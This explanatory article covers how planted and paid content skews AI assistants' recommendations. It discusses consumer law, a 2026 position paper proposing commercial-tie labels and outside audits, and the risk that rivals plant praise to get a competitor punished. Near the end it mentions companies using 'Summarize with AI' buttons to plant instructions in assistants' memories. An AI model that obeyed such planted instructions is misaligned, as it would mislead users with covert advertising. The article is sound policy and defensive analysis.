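China's unfair competition law bans businesses from organising fake reviews or transactions to help others advertise falsely. The posting services exposed by the March 2026 consumer-rights gala were therefore probably already illegal when the programme aired. The OECD has since added a Chinese case of this kind to its public record of AI incidents. But a campaign costs $14 and takes half an hour, so fines may not deter many sellers.

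Propagandists and pranksters mostly fall outside consumer law, since they aren't selling anything.

### Labels and outside audits

US rules also require advertisers to make paid promotion recognisable. A blogger who labels a kettle review "sponsored" complies, but an assistant that summarises the review may omit the label. The user then mistakes an advertisement for advice, although nobody has lied.

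*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that the label should therefore appear in the AI's answer. Assistants would mark an answer when a source behind it has a commercial tie to what the answer recommends. To avoid false accusations, they would rely on clear signals, such as affiliate links (which pay the site for each sale) and the standard web tag for sponsored links. The paper also proposes a "Why this answer" panel and a button that shows evidence from a separate search, so users can see what the first search left out.

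The other half of the proposal is outside audits. An auditor would ask several assistants a fixed set of questions daily for two weeks, then weekly, and record which brands and sites appear. The estimated cost is $50–$300. Each question would need many wordings, because in a small test of 30 question pairs, rewording a question always changed which sites Gemini models cited. Such an audit can show that a brand suddenly appears everywhere, but it can't show whether the cause was a planted post, a good review or a change in the search engine.

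The paper answers several objections. Some critics say citations already let users check an answer, but the paper responds that citations show only the pages the system chose, not the ones it passed over. Others say better filters will make labels unnecessary. The paper argues that filters look for false or malicious text, while much paid promotion is accurate. Critics also argue that labels will often be wrong and will make people distrust true statements. The paper accepts that risk and suggests testing different wordings on users and adding a note that a commercial tie doesn't make a claim false.

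A more awkward problem is that the clear signals are mostly voluntary. A reviewer who honestly tags an affiliate link would get a label, while an agency that hides its client's payment would not. Labels could then favour the people they are meant to expose. The paper acknowledges that covert promoters can already outdo open ones and proposes that platforms demote sites that conceal payments, but platforms would first have to find those sites.

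### When a rival planted the praise

Any penalty for planted text also raises the question of who planted it. The company that the text praises is the obvious suspect, but a competitor could have posted it to get that company punished.

Suppose planted praise wins Varnley 10 extra buyers if Google misses it, and Google misses it half the time. If Google only ignores the posts it catches, Varnley gains 5 buyers on average and has a reason to keep trying. If Google also demotes Varnley's own site, and the demotion drives away 30 buyers, Varnley loses 10 buyers on average and stops. But its rival Brunholt can now spend $14 on clumsy praise for the Varnley, make sure Google notices it, and deprive Varnley of 30 buyers.

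After Google began penalising link schemes in 2012, site owners also worried that a rival could buy bad links to their sites. Google responded that year with a tool for disowning links. Varnley has no comparable way to disown a stranger's comment, and readers could not tell from a denial alone whether it was true.

Ignoring planted text is safe even when nobody knows who posted it, but punishing the beneficiary requires evidence of their involvement, such as a payment, a contract or control of the account. The US rule on fake reviews has a similar safeguard, making a company that buys reviews liable only if it knew or should have known they were fake. Evidence is sometimes easy to find, as when Microsoft caught 31 companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons on their own websites to plant instructions in assistants' memories. A Reddit post from a hired account doesn't show who paid for it,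 and the only way to find out may be through the records of Reddit or the posting service.
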